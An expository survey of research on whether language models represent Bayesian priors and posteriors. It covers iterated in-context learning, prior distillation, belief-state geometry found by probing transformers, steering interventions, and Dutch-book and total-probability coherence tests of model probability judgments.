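Nobody knows whether predictive Monte Carlo works for large language models, and there is no agreement on which latent quantity to compute from a page of generated text. Researchers have instead adapted methods that psychologists use to recover people's priors.

In 2024, Griffiths and colleagues gave GPT-4 a task from a 2006 experiment on people. The model had to predict a total from a partial amount, such as a man's life span from his present age or a film's final gross from its earnings so far. The Bayesian analysis assumes that we meet the man at a random moment of his life. If his total life span is T, the chance of meeting him at age t is proportional to 1/T when T is at least t, and zero otherwise. The posterior probability of T is therefore proportional to its prior probability divided by T, and zero for T below t. The prediction is the posterior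 median.

The pattern of predictions depends on the shape of the prior. If the prior is a power law, proportional to 1/T^γ, the posterior median is 2^(1/γ) times the present amount. With γ = 1, the best prediction is $60 million for a film that has earned $30 million and $200 million for one that has earned $100 million. With a bell-shaped prior, the prediction is not a fixed multiple of the present amount. GPT-4's answers about life spans fitted a bell curve with a mean of 78.9 years and a standard deviation of 9.5. Under that prior, the predicted life span is about 78 for a man of 30 and between 82 and 83 for a man of 75.

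Griffiths and colleagues found that the priors they recovered for eight such quantities resembled both the real distributions and people's priors, though they described the results as preliminary. Their analysis requires the researcher to choose a family of possible priors and then fit its parameters, so it cannot reveal a prior with an unexpected shape.

### Iterated in-context learning

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, avoided choosing a shape for the prior by using each answer to generate the next question. They told GPT-4 a man's age and asked it to predict his life span. A program then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted life span, and asked GPT-4 again without any record of the previous round. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each quantity.

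The procedure comes from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the one before. It leads to the prior for the following reason. Suppose that the hypotheses h at some round already have the prior distribution p(h). Data drawn from p(d | h) then have the overall distribution p(d). If the learner draws its next hypothesis from the posterior p(h | d), the new hypotheses have the distribution

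Σ_d p(d) × p(h | d) = p(h)

A round therefore leaves the prior unchanged, and under mild conditions the chain's distribution approaches the prior from any starting point. Statisticians call this alternation Gibbs sampling.

Suppose one coin in ten in the box is heads-heavy and the learner sees one toss per round. If the chain starts from a heads-heavy coin, the probability that the learner names a heads-heavy coin is 25% after one round, 13% after two and 10% after three, which matches the prior.

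The argument assumes that the model samples its answers from its posterior instead of reporting its best guess, and that its prior and likelihood stay the same from round to round. It also assumes that the way the program generates data matches the model's likelihood, and that the chain runs long enough. Zhu and Griffiths set GPT-4 to sample its answers at random, but they acknowledge that treating the model as an approximate Bayesian is an assumption.

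The chains for life spans settled after two rounds, and those for film grosses after 11 of the 12 rounds. For all six everyday quantities, the most common values matched those from human experiments. The distributions sometimes differed, especially for the reigns of pharaohs, which people tend to overestimate and GPT-4 estimated more accurately. Zhu and Griffiths had to compare the distributions by eye, because the human data were available only as published figures.

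They ran a stricter check using questions about whether a protein switches a gene on or off. They recovered a prior over the strength of such effects and used it in a Bayesian model to predict GPT-4's answers to new questions of the same kind. When the protein switched the gene on, the recovered prior predicted the answers slightly better than a uniform prior, with a typical error of 0.19 against 0.21. When the protein switched the gene off, the error was slightly worse, at 0.27 against 0.26, although the predictions correlated more strongly with the answers. Overall, the recovered prior explained little more than a uniform prior did.

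Chains about the future depend on even more doubtful assumptions. Zhu and Griffiths told GPT-4 the year in which human-level AI arrived and asked when superhuman AI would follow. They then drew the next year for human-level AI uniformly between 2024 and GPT-4's answer. The median answer was 2042. This is the median of GPT-4's prior only if its answers also treat the first date as uniformly distributed between 2024 and the second. There were no human data for comparison.

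### Repeating the experiments on newer models

In the coin version of the experiment, GPT-4 saw the results of ten tosses and predicted the number of heads in 100 more. The program then set the coin's bias to that percentage for the next ten tosses. The chains of predictions ended near 0 or 100% heads, as they do with people. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) showed that a model without any prior could produce the same result.

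Suppose the model repeats the observed frequency, so that three heads in ten becomes a prediction of 30 in 100. The next ten tosses then average three heads but may have two or five. The count drifts at random until it reaches zero or ten, where it stays because the model then predicts only tails or only heads. The average across chains stays at three, so chains that begin with three heads end at all heads 30% of the time and at all tails 70% of the time. Cui and Yu call the result a "false prior".

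They proposed running the chains from different starting values. A chain that samples from a posterior forgets where it began, and a chain that copies frequencies does not. Tests on six models from 2024 gave varied results for coins:

- GPT-4o mini's final distribution depended on the starting value, almost exactly as the copying model predicts.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku settled on a bell shape around 50% heads from every start, and Llama 3.1 70B settled on low values.
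- GPT-4o always ended at all heads. It avoided predicting zero heads, so its chains could get stuck only at the other end. Gemma 2 2B showed the opposite pattern.

GPT-4o therefore passes the test, but as Cui and Yu point out, its final distribution comes from the procedure and does not reflect a belief that coins always land heads. Forgetting the starting value is necessary for recovering a prior but not sufficient.

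All six models passed the test for life spans, which Cui and Yu take as evidence of sampling. But a model that always reported the best guess from the bell-shaped prior above would also pass. It would answer about 78 for any young man and up to 85 for a man in his late seventies, so nearly all of its answers would fall between about 78 and 85 wherever the chain began. Those answers would have roughly the right centre but a much narrower spread than the prior.

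A 2026 method from Cheng and colleagues does not need the chain. It reads the probability that a model gives to each answer, and treats the log-odds of an answer as the sum of a fixed preference, the evidence in the prompt and random noise. When the prompts contain no evidence, as with the random strings of letters they used, estimating the preference amounts to averaging the log-odds over many prompts, with a slight pull towards equal probabilities. The method recovered a known prior from synthetic data. Applied to Gemma 3 4B, it showed a strong preference for a single alphabetic shift, possibly because the traditional Caesar cipher always shifts letters by three places.

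The experiments also used questions that mention two people but give too little information to choose between them, so that "unknown" is the right answer. Gemma 3 4B had similar scores for disability and religion on a standard measure of social bias, but the recovered distributions showed different reasons for those scores. On disability, the model seldom chose "unknown" and gave substantial probability to both the stereotyped answer and its opposite. On religion, it mostly chose "unknown", but the remaining probability leaned towards the stereotype. None of these prompts contained evidence, so the experiments do not test whether the models combine their preferences with evidence as Bayes' rule requires.

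Another test of a recovered prior is whether it helps with prediction. *What Language Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) puts priors from four language models into an ordinary Bayesian model and scores its predictions. These were better overall than the predictions the language models made directly from examples. The priors from Gemma 3 27B gave worse predictions than those from the older Gemma 2 27B, apparently because they were more confident, and a confident prior does more damage when it is wrong.

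### Putting a known prior into a network

A method for finding priors needs a positive control, a case where the researcher already knows the right answer. The coin network is one, because its training program used a uniform prior. A more ambitious one is the formal-language experiment from the opening section, which McCoy and Griffiths (2023) report in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*.

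One of the languages contains the strings that have an A, then one or more Cs, then an F or a B. The Bayesian model builds such rules from a small set of parts and gives higher prior probability to rules with fewer parts. McCoy and Griffiths trained a recurrent network in many episodes. In each episode, they drew a language from this prior, copied the network, trained the copy on a few of the language's strings, and tested it on others. They then adjusted the original network's starting weights so that a new copy would have made smaller errors. The prior is supposed to lie in these starting weights. The data are training examples, which change the weights, unlike examples in a prompt.

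In tests on 56 new languages, the network with the distilled prior needed about as many strings as the Bayesian model, while an ordinary network with the same design needed about ten times as many. The network with the distilled prior took at most 2.5 minutes to learn a language, which could take the Bayesian model up to seven days. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths, 2024) applied the same approach to learning concepts from a few examples.

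Researchers dispute whether the network acquired the intended prior. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) objects that a good starting point is not a prior, because a prior would keep restraining the network however long it trained. When training on 10 or 100 strings, McCoy and Griffiths had stopped after 6 to 15 passes through them. When Well and colleagues continued to 55 passes, the network's predictions for new strings got worse, most clearly for languages with a large variety of strings.

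They also criticize the score for considering only the 25 most probable strings of each language. In one language, every string is a number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings, none with more than 16 As, the network had a perfect score but had not learned this rule. It correctly predicted where a string ends only for strings with up to 38 As, whereas the Bayesian model had found the rule and would be right at any length.

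In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) varied the prior by drawing training languages from a set of 5,000 they had built, with a preference for either simple or more complex ones. If a network acquires the prior it is trained on, the preference for complexity should make it worse at learning simple languages from a few strings, but the two kinds of network did equally well. Training on a single language could help just as much, provided that the language required counting, such as one whose strings have equal numbers of As, Bs and Cs in that order. A type of recurrent network that cannot learn to count gained nothing from the same training. Goodale and colleagues conclude that the training gives a network useful mechanisms, such as a counter, rather than a prior for simplicity. They inferred the counter from these results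 and earlier studies, without examining the networks' internal activity.

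## Looking for the posterior inside the network

The evidence so far comes from networks' forecasts and the sequences they generate. Even predictive Monte Carlo recovers a posterior using only generated tokens. But a network can match the ideal forecasts without representing the probabilities of any hypotheses. For the box of coins, a running count of heads minus tails is enough. Researchers have therefore examined networks' internal activity to find out whether it contains the posterior and whether the network uses it.

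### Hidden Markov models and belief states

Much of this research uses hidden Markov models, in which a chain of hidden states emits tokens and an observer sees only the tokens. The observer's belief state is the posterior over the hidden states given the tokens so far. Unlike a coin's bias, the hidden state can change during the sequence, so older tokens can become less informative about the current state.

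*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability 0.85 and each of the other tokens with probability 0.075.

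Before any token, each state has probability 1/3. If the first token is A, the belief state becomes 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. Suppose the next token is B.

| Step | State 1 (A) | State 2 (B) | State 3 (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Allow for a possible move | 0.773 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Probability of B in each state | 0.075 | 0.850 | 0.075 |
| Multiply the last two rows | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.009 |
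| Divide by the total, 0.163 | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

The total of 0.163 is also the probability that the ideal predictor gave to B beforehand. Shai and colleagues write all these steps as one formula, in which b is the row of beliefs and T_B is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state and emitting B:

new b = b T_B / (sum of the entries of b T_B)

Reversing the tokens to B and then A would give state 1 a probability of 0.593 instead of 0.355. The probability of state 1 never exceeds about 0.989, however long the run of As, because the process may have just moved to another state.

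A belief over three states is a point in a triangle (in general, a simplex) whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Each token shrinks and distorts the whole triangle towards that token's corner, and the next token does the same to the result. The beliefs an observer can reach therefore form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

### A fractal in the residual stream

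A transformer alternates between attention layers, which gather information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. It keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to this vector. Researchers look for a quantity in the vector by fitting a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the vector's entries plus a constant.

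Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer, with a residual stream of 64 entries, to predict the next token of Mess3 sequences. They then ran every possible input of up to ten tokens through the network, calculated the exact belief state for each, and fitted a linear probe to predict the belief state's three probabilities from the final residual stream. The probe's outputs, plotted in the triangle, closely resembled the predicted fractal.

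A probe with enough freedom might produce such a picture from almost anything, so they ran three controls:

- They fitted the probe on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%. The fractal was still there, with a similar error.
- They assigned the belief states to the wrong inputs, which keeps the fractal's shape but breaks its link to the tokens. The probe then sent every input to the centre of the triangle.
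- They repeated the analysis at several points in training. The pattern emerged gradually, and the probe's error fell as the network's loss fell.

Mess3 has a weakness as a test, because the ideal next-token probabilities determine the belief state. The ideal probability that the next token is A is 0.114 + 0.659 × the belief in state 1, and the same formula links the other two tokens to the other two states. Any network that forecasts accurately must therefore contain enough information to recover the belief state. The experiment also showed that this information has a simple linear form.

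Another process provides a harder test. It emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. An observer who doesn't know where in the cycle the sequence began has to infer it from the bits, and there are 36 distinct belief states the observer can reach. Many of these give the same next-token forecast. An observer who knows that the first random bit is due and one who knows that the second is due both forecast 50% for each value, but after seeing that bit, only the latter can predict the next one with certainty.

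Shai and colleagues found these distinctions in the trained transformer. They measured the distance between every pair of belief states the probe recovered. These distances agreed closely with those between the exact belief states (R² = 0.95) and much less with those between the next-token forecasts (R² = 0.31). The probe worked only on the residual streams of all layers together, not on any single layer's.

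A recurrent network would have to keep such distinctions, because its memory is all that later steps receive about earlier tokens. The argument is weaker for a transformer, which can gather information from earlier tokens again at every position, and Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication is less obvious there. They also cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts this process perfectly, although its residual stream does not represent the belief states linearly. Optimal prediction therefore does not require a linear representation, so the probe result describes what training happened to produce.

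These processes have three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. For a board game or ordinary language, the simplex would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network could hold at most a compressed version of its belief state.

### How attention approximates the update

Bayes' rule updates the belief state one token at a time, each time starting from the previous belief. An attention layer instead combines all the earlier tokens at once in a weighted sum. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) studies how one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 handle this difference.

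They found two fractals. The one at the end of the network matched the exact belief states. The one between the attention layer and the feed-forward layer had a different shape, which they explained by assuming that attention treats every token as separate evidence:

belief ≈ prior + sum over tokens of [P(state now | that token alone) − prior]

In a noisier Mess3 process, the hidden state changes to each of the other two with probability 0.15 and emits its matching token with probability 0.6. After A and then B, the B alone would give the three states probabilities of 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20, and the A alone, one step older, would give 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. The formula combines these into 0.347, 0.527 and 0.127, while the exact belief is 0.316, 0.513 and 0.171. For the less noisy process in the table above, the same formula gives state 3 a "probability" of −0.145, so some later step has to correct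 the sum. Piotrowski and colleagues found that the feed-forward layer does this by stretching and compressing the first fractal into the second, although they did not fully work out the mathematics. The formula matched the activity after attention closely when the probability of the matching token was between 0.2 and 0.6, and less well outside that range.

In theory, a token's contribution should also be multiplied by 1 − 3x with every step, where x is the probability of moving to each other state. The trained networks' attention weights followed this curve closely, at 0.55 per step for x = 0.15. When x is above 1/3, the factor is negative, so the contributions should alternate in sign. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a network with a single attention head (one set of attention weights) should be unable to reproduce this pattern. Such networks recovered only part of the belief geometry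 and predicted worse. Adding a second head, which supplied the negative contributions, fixed both problems.

This is better evidence of a mechanism than a successful probe, because the theory predicted the network's attention pattern and the conditions under which it would fail. But the vectors for the first two positions in a sequence pointed in the opposite direction from the one predicted, and Piotrowski and colleagues do not know why.

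Later work extends the idea to other processes. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) replaces the belief state with a predictive vector, which determines the probability of every possible continuation, so histories with nearby vectors must have similar probabilities for what comes next. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) studies interacting agents and describes a 2026 experiment by Shai and others on transformers trained on constrained random walks. Those networks computed a summary of the history, then turned it into a forecast, and they used the same intermediate representation across variants of the task.

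### Comparing architectures on tasks with exact posteriors

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) asked in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* which kinds of network can carry out such inference. They built tasks whose posterior can be calculated exactly, with so many possible hypotheses that no network could memorize them.

In the code task, a hidden code matches 20 symbols one-to-one with 20 outputs, and the network receives the pairs one by one. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible codes. The ideal forecast spreads its probability evenly over the unused outputs, so its entropy falls from 4.32 bits at the first prediction to 1 bit at the nineteenth. In another task, each sequence comes from a new hidden Markov model with five states and five tokens, and begins with a header describing the model. In a recall task, the network receives 16 pairs of symbols and must then give the partners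 of some of those symbols.

For the first two tasks, the score is the average difference, in bits, between the entropies of the network's forecast and the ideal forecast. Two different forecasts can have the same entropy, so Agarwal and colleagues also measured the transformers' KL divergence from the ideal forecasts, which was below 0.001 nats on both tasks (a nat is 1.44 bits).

| Network | Code (error in bits) | Hidden Markov model (error in bits) | Recall (accuracy) |
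|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba, which updates a fixed-size memory and lets each input control what it keeps | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM, an older recurrent network | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 1.85 | 0.40 | At chance |

Agarwal and colleagues explain the scores in terms of three abilities. The code task requires a network to accumulate evidence about a fixed fact. The hidden Markov model task also requires it to carry a belief forward as the state changes, and the recall task requires it to retrieve a stored item by its content. On their account, transformers have all three abilities, Mamba has the first two, LSTMs have only the first, and feed-forward networks have none.

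The table supports some of these claims better than others. The LSTM clearly failed two tasks, but Mamba's 97.8% is hardly a failure, and Mamba mainly needed more training. Agarwal and colleagues limit their conclusions to standard training and say the gaps might narrow under other conditions. The transformer's score on the hidden Markov model also depends heavily on design details. A different transformer, tuned for the task and with about the same number of weights, had an error of 0.000075 bits, about 650 times smaller than the one in the table.

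They also tested the tuned transformer, which was trained on sequences of 20 observations, on longer sequences. Its error rose smoothly past the training length, to 0.0125 bits at 30 observations and 0.0288 at 50. This suggests the network had learned an updating rule that also works approximately on longer sequences.

Agarwal and colleagues then argued that attention selects the relevant information and the feed-forward layers do most of the numerical updating. In the code task, the vectors that the first layer uses to look up different symbols were closer to perpendicular than random vectors would be, and attention in deeper layers narrowed to the hypotheses that were still possible. To locate the updating, they fitted linear probes for the posterior entropy before each layer and applied the same probes after it. The probes' predictions improved most across the feed-forward layers.

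Deleting any layer of the code transformer raised its error more than tenfold. A transformer with no attention in its top two layers, trained on the hidden Markov models, still had an error of only 0.0016 bits at the training length, but its error rose to 0.56 bits at 30 observations and 1.79 bits at 50.

Deleting a part shows that the network needs it, but not that the network's procedure is Bayesian, because deletion would harm any procedure that runs through several layers. The code task is also less informative than it looks, since the unused outputs are always equally likely. A network can therefore make the ideal prediction by keeping a list of used outputs, without multiplying probabilities. This shortcut does not work for the hidden Markov models.

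### What a probe can establish

Another way to compare a network with the ideal is to treat both as machines that move from one internal state to another. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* did this for small recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown payoffs. For a coin, the ideal machine's state is the counts of heads and tails. The researchers gave both machines the same inputs and trained a small neural network to translate the ideal machine's states into the recurrent network's memory states. They ran the recurrent network's output function on the translated states and checked whether it gave the ideal outputs. They repeated the test in the other direction.

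The translations worked well, and the outputs agreed closely. This goes further than a probe, because the network's own machinery produced the outputs. However, the translated states often matched those of a trained network no better than those of an untrained one. The researchers suspect a reservoir effect, in which a recurrent network with random weights retains traces of its inputs and a flexible translation can extract the counts from them. Successfully translating the states is therefore not evidence that training put the posterior in them.

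Shai and colleagues' shuffling control does not rule out this effect, because an untrained network's activity also depends on its real inputs. Their comparison across training is more relevant, since the probe's error fell as the network learned. A linear probe is also less able than a multi-layer translator to do the calculation itself.

Even so, a quantity can be present in a network's activity without affecting its output. Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether their transformers use the belief states to carry out Bayesian updating. To test this, a researcher could replace the activity for one belief with the activity for another and check whether the forecast changes to match. In a stricter experiment, the researcher would then supply another token and check whether the new forecast follows from the substituted belief by Bayes' rule. The stricter experiment is harder in a transformer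 than in a recurrent network, because later positions gather information from all the earlier tokens again and could undo the change.

### Interventions in large language models

Nobody knows the exact belief state for ordinary text, so researchers either give language models artificial tasks or search for shapes that look like a simplex.

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, gave language models prompts with up to eight labelled words, such as "happy is positive", and calculated a posterior for the proportion of positive words. In four of five models, the last layer's activity along its direction of greatest variation correlated with the entropy of this posterior, at about 0.65 to 0.80. In the fifth, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, whose attention works on compressed vectors, the correlation was 0.03.

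One of their controls raises a problem. When they shuffled the labels within a prompt, the models' activity largely stopped moving along this direction as they added examples, which they took as evidence that the direction tracks the posterior. But the posterior they define depends only on how many labels of each kind a prompt contains, which shuffling does not change. The models must have been responding to the pairing of words with labels, which does not affect that posterior.

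They then intervened on Pythia-410M, a small open model, by removing the corresponding direction from its activity at five layers. The direction's correlation with the entropy of the model's forecasts fell from 0.27 to 0.07, but the accuracy of the model's uncertainty changed by less than 1%. Removing random directions improved that accuracy slightly. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the direction is a "representational trace" of the inference and does not carry it out. The model may represent its uncertainty in many directions, in which case removing one at each layer would have little effect.

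Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for simplexes in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B. Levinson extracted 16,384 features from one layer with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into separate features. Levinson then grouped related features, fitted a simplex to each group and selected 13 groups for closer study. If a group represents a belief, a position inside its simplex should predict the next token better than any single feature does. Five of the 13 groups passed this test on at least one set of examples, while none of the three groups built from random features did.

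Levinson also steered the model by pushing its activity towards one corner of a simplex and letting it continue the text. Another language model judged whether the continuation fitted that corner's description. The random groups scored between 0.15 and 0.36, about as well as most of the real ones. Only one group that passed the prediction test scored higher, at 0.42. Its corners seem to correspond to the first, second and third person.

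That group is weak evidence of a belief state. It passed the prediction test for examples near the corners but failed for those in the interior, where a mixture of hypotheses should matter most. The judge could not reliably recognize the group's second-person corner even in ordinary text. The other four groups that passed the prediction test were not steered because the descriptions of their corners were not reliable enough, so nobody knows whether they affect the output. Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

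The clearest effect of an intervention comes from a numerical task in *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's forecast for the next one closely matched that distribution. When the mean varied and the standard deviation stayed the same, the model's internal activity lay along a smooth curve.

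In another test, the distribution's mean changed from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The model's forecasts moved quickly to the new mean but became too widely spread, and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. A predictor that assumed a single fixed distribution would still forecast a mean of about 392 after 300 of the new numbers. The model therefore behaved as if its prior allowed the source to change.

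Sarfati and colleagues intervened by moving final-layer activity from lists with a mean of 300 towards the activity for a mean of 700, stopping where the forecast's mean was 500. Moving it in a straight line made the forecast much wider than the intended standard deviation of 100, while moving it along the curve kept the forecast close to the intended distribution. Other researchers model steering as a change in a model's belief.

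The result shows that the shape of the activity matters for controlling a forecast. It is weaker evidence about inference, because the final layer feeds almost directly into the output, and any large enough change there will alter the forecast. It also doesn't show whether the model would treat the altered activity as a belief and update it correctly. One could test this by making the change in an earlier layer, adding more numbers to the list, and comparing the new forecasts with those that Bayes' rule gives.

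## Checking a language model's probabilities against each other

Analysts cannot compute an ideal predictor for a large language model trained on ordinary text, but they can check whether several related probabilities from the model could all come from one consistent set of beliefs. If a model gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.3 and no rain a probability of 0.8, the two add up to more than 1, so at least one is wrong whether or not it rains.

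### Incoherence that resembles people's

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 on 24 pairs of events. Half the pairs were about the weather on a random day in England, such as "rainy" and "cold", and half were about politics and society. For each pair they asked separately for the probabilities of A, of B, of both, of either, and of one without the other. They then combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as these:

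- P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)
- P(A) + P(B without A) − P(A or B)

When people answer such questions, the first sum, which has two plus terms and two minus terms, averages near zero. The second has an extra plus term and comes out positive, and sums with two extra plus terms are about twice as far from zero. All four models showed the same kind of pattern. The larger models deviated less, but none was perfectly coherent.

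Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the pattern comes from Bayesian inference. In their preferred account, a judge imagines N cases, counts how often the event happens, and combines the count with a prior centred on 0.5. If θ is the underlying probability and β the strength of the prior, the average judgment is

(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

With N = 8 and β = 1, the judgment is 0.8θ + 0.1, where θ is the underlying probability. Suppose the underlying probabilities are 0.3 for A, 0.2 for B without A, and 0.5 for A or B, which are consistent because 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The judgments are then 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, so the second sum is 0.34 + 0.26 − 0.50 = 0.10 instead of zero. Each judgment is a reasonable Bayesian estimate on its own, but the judge has applied the prior separately to three related questions.

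The evidence for this account is weak. A rival theory, in which random noise corrupts the imagined cases, predicts the same pattern, and the models' answers did not clearly fit one theory better than the other. Someone who answered 0.5 to every question would also produce positive sums.

### Dutch books

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Treating a probability as a fair price means that someone who gives an event a probability of 0.6 should be willing to buy or sell, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes, exactly one of which must occur. A bookmaker can sell both tickets for $1.10 to someone who bets at these probabilities and will pay out exactly $1, so the bettor is certain to lose 10 cents. If the prices added up to 90 cents, the bookmaker would buy both tickets and again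 gain 10 cents.

De Finetti proved that a finite set of stated probabilities is coherent if and only if no Dutch book against it exists. Searching for bets that guarantee a profit therefore checks every rule of probability at once, without needing to know which events happened. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses a linear program to find the largest guaranteed profit per $1 of tickets, counted by face value. In the example, this profit is 5 cents. It equals the smallest adjustment that makes the probabilities coherent, which here means lowering 0.6 and 0.5 by 0.05 each.

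Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models the past 60 daily returns of a stock and asked for the probabilities of 14 events for the next day's return, such as a return between 0 and 1 standard deviation, each in a separate conversation. In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 0.3833 for one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for one between −1 and 1, though the first two add up to only 0.7833. Over 100 cases, the average profit guaranteed by betting against a model's probabilities ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2.

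In 95% of cases, GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times it was asked a question, so randomness explains little of its incoherence. How the questions were asked mattered much more. When all 14 events appeared in one prompt, the guaranteed profit fell almost to the level that rounding would produce. Adding an irrelevant remark to the separate prompts, such as one about a phone battery being at 70%, raised the profit, in some cases about tenfold. Filbry and colleagues likewise found that the stronger models were mostly coherent within one conversation but often incoherent across conversations.

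The measured consistency of a model's probabilities depends on how they are read. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested whether the probabilities that Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, gives to a statement and its negation add up to 1. The violation was 0.293 using the probability of the model's first token and 0.122 when the model wrote its probability as a number.

A model's next-token forecasts define a probability for every text, so they cannot be incoherent in this sense. A Dutch book exploits mismatches between the model's answers to different prompts about probability, and nothing in the network guarantees that those answers come from a single set of beliefs. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) recommends giving the model one role, such as weather forecaster, for a whole batch of questions, because it is unclear whether answers given in different roles should agree.

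### The law of total probability

A more demanding check involves a hidden fact z. The law of total probability requires

P(X) = P(z) × P(X | z) + P(not z) × P(X | not z)

Suppose X is a claim in a newspaper and z is the hypothesis that the newspaper is careful. A model gives z a probability of 0.7, and gives the claim a probability of 0.8 if the newspaper is careful and 0.3 if it is not. Together these imply a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65 for the claim. When prompted directly for that probability, the model gives 0.75. The log-odds are ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 for the direct answer and ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62 for the implied one, so the residual, which is the difference between them, is about 0.48. A bookmaker betting against the model at these probabilities could make a sure profit from the gap between 0.75 and 0.65. Some of the bets would assume one kind of newspaper and be refunded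 if it turned out to be the other.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) applied this check to seven recent models. One question is whether a textile plant will close, given reports from three sources and their track records. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%. By exact calculation, the probability that a particular newspaper is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is not, so the overall probability of closure is 0.307. Other questions concern mechanical faults and claims made up of several linked parts. Some prompts give every number, while others use words such as "usually". Each question went into a separate conversation.

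A residual may mean that the model's judgments conflict, or only that its answers vary with the wording. To tell these apart, Potash asked some questions in three wordings. Residuals of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 suggest a lasting conflict, while residuals of 0.5, −0.4 and −0.1 average to zero and suggest unstable answers. Averaging over three wordings still leaves a third of the noise variance, so Potash subtracted this from the mean of the squared averages and took the square root to get the persistent residual.

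| Model | Mean size of residual | Persistent residual | Rewording noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

The figures are in log-odds. The first column is an average over 90 questions in one wording, and the other two come from a subset asked in all three wordings, so the columns don't add up. For the two most coherent models, the direct answer and the total differed by less than 2 percentage points on average.

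GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same mean residual, but much more of Gemini's remained after correcting for wording. Averaging several answers would remove much of GLM's inconsistency but little of Gemini's. The persistent residual was statistically distinguishable from zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. The estimates rest on only 83 comparisons, and the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 0 to 0.14.

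Arithmetic was not the models' main difficulty. On simple problems that stated every number, no model's mean residual exceeded 0.055. On claims with several linked parts and only verbal descriptions of the evidence, it reached 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. More reasoning did not help either. DeepSeek used about 16,900 tokens of reasoning per answer and GPT-6.1 Sol about 400, and a model's answers were no more coherent for the wordings of a question that it reasoned about longer. Checking only whether each model's probabilities for the possible values of the hidden fact added up to 1 would have missed most of these failures, because the sum was nearly always about 1.

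### Updating on evidence

Bayes' rule also connects a model's probabilities before and after it receives evidence. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov et al., 2025) tests this connection using only the model's own probabilities. In one prompt, a person's favourite author might be Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the person prefers "social observers". If the model gives this evidence twice the probability when the favourite author is Austen as when it is Shakespeare, the evidence should double the model's odds on Austen over Shakespeare.

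The researchers calculated the expected and actual changes in log-odds for 6,460 combinations, each with two options, a piece of evidence, and a preceding conversation. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the expected and actual changes. It rose from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model, with 0.14 billion weights, to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 14.8 billion. Across all the models, the coefficient correlated at 0.906 with the logarithm of the number of weights.

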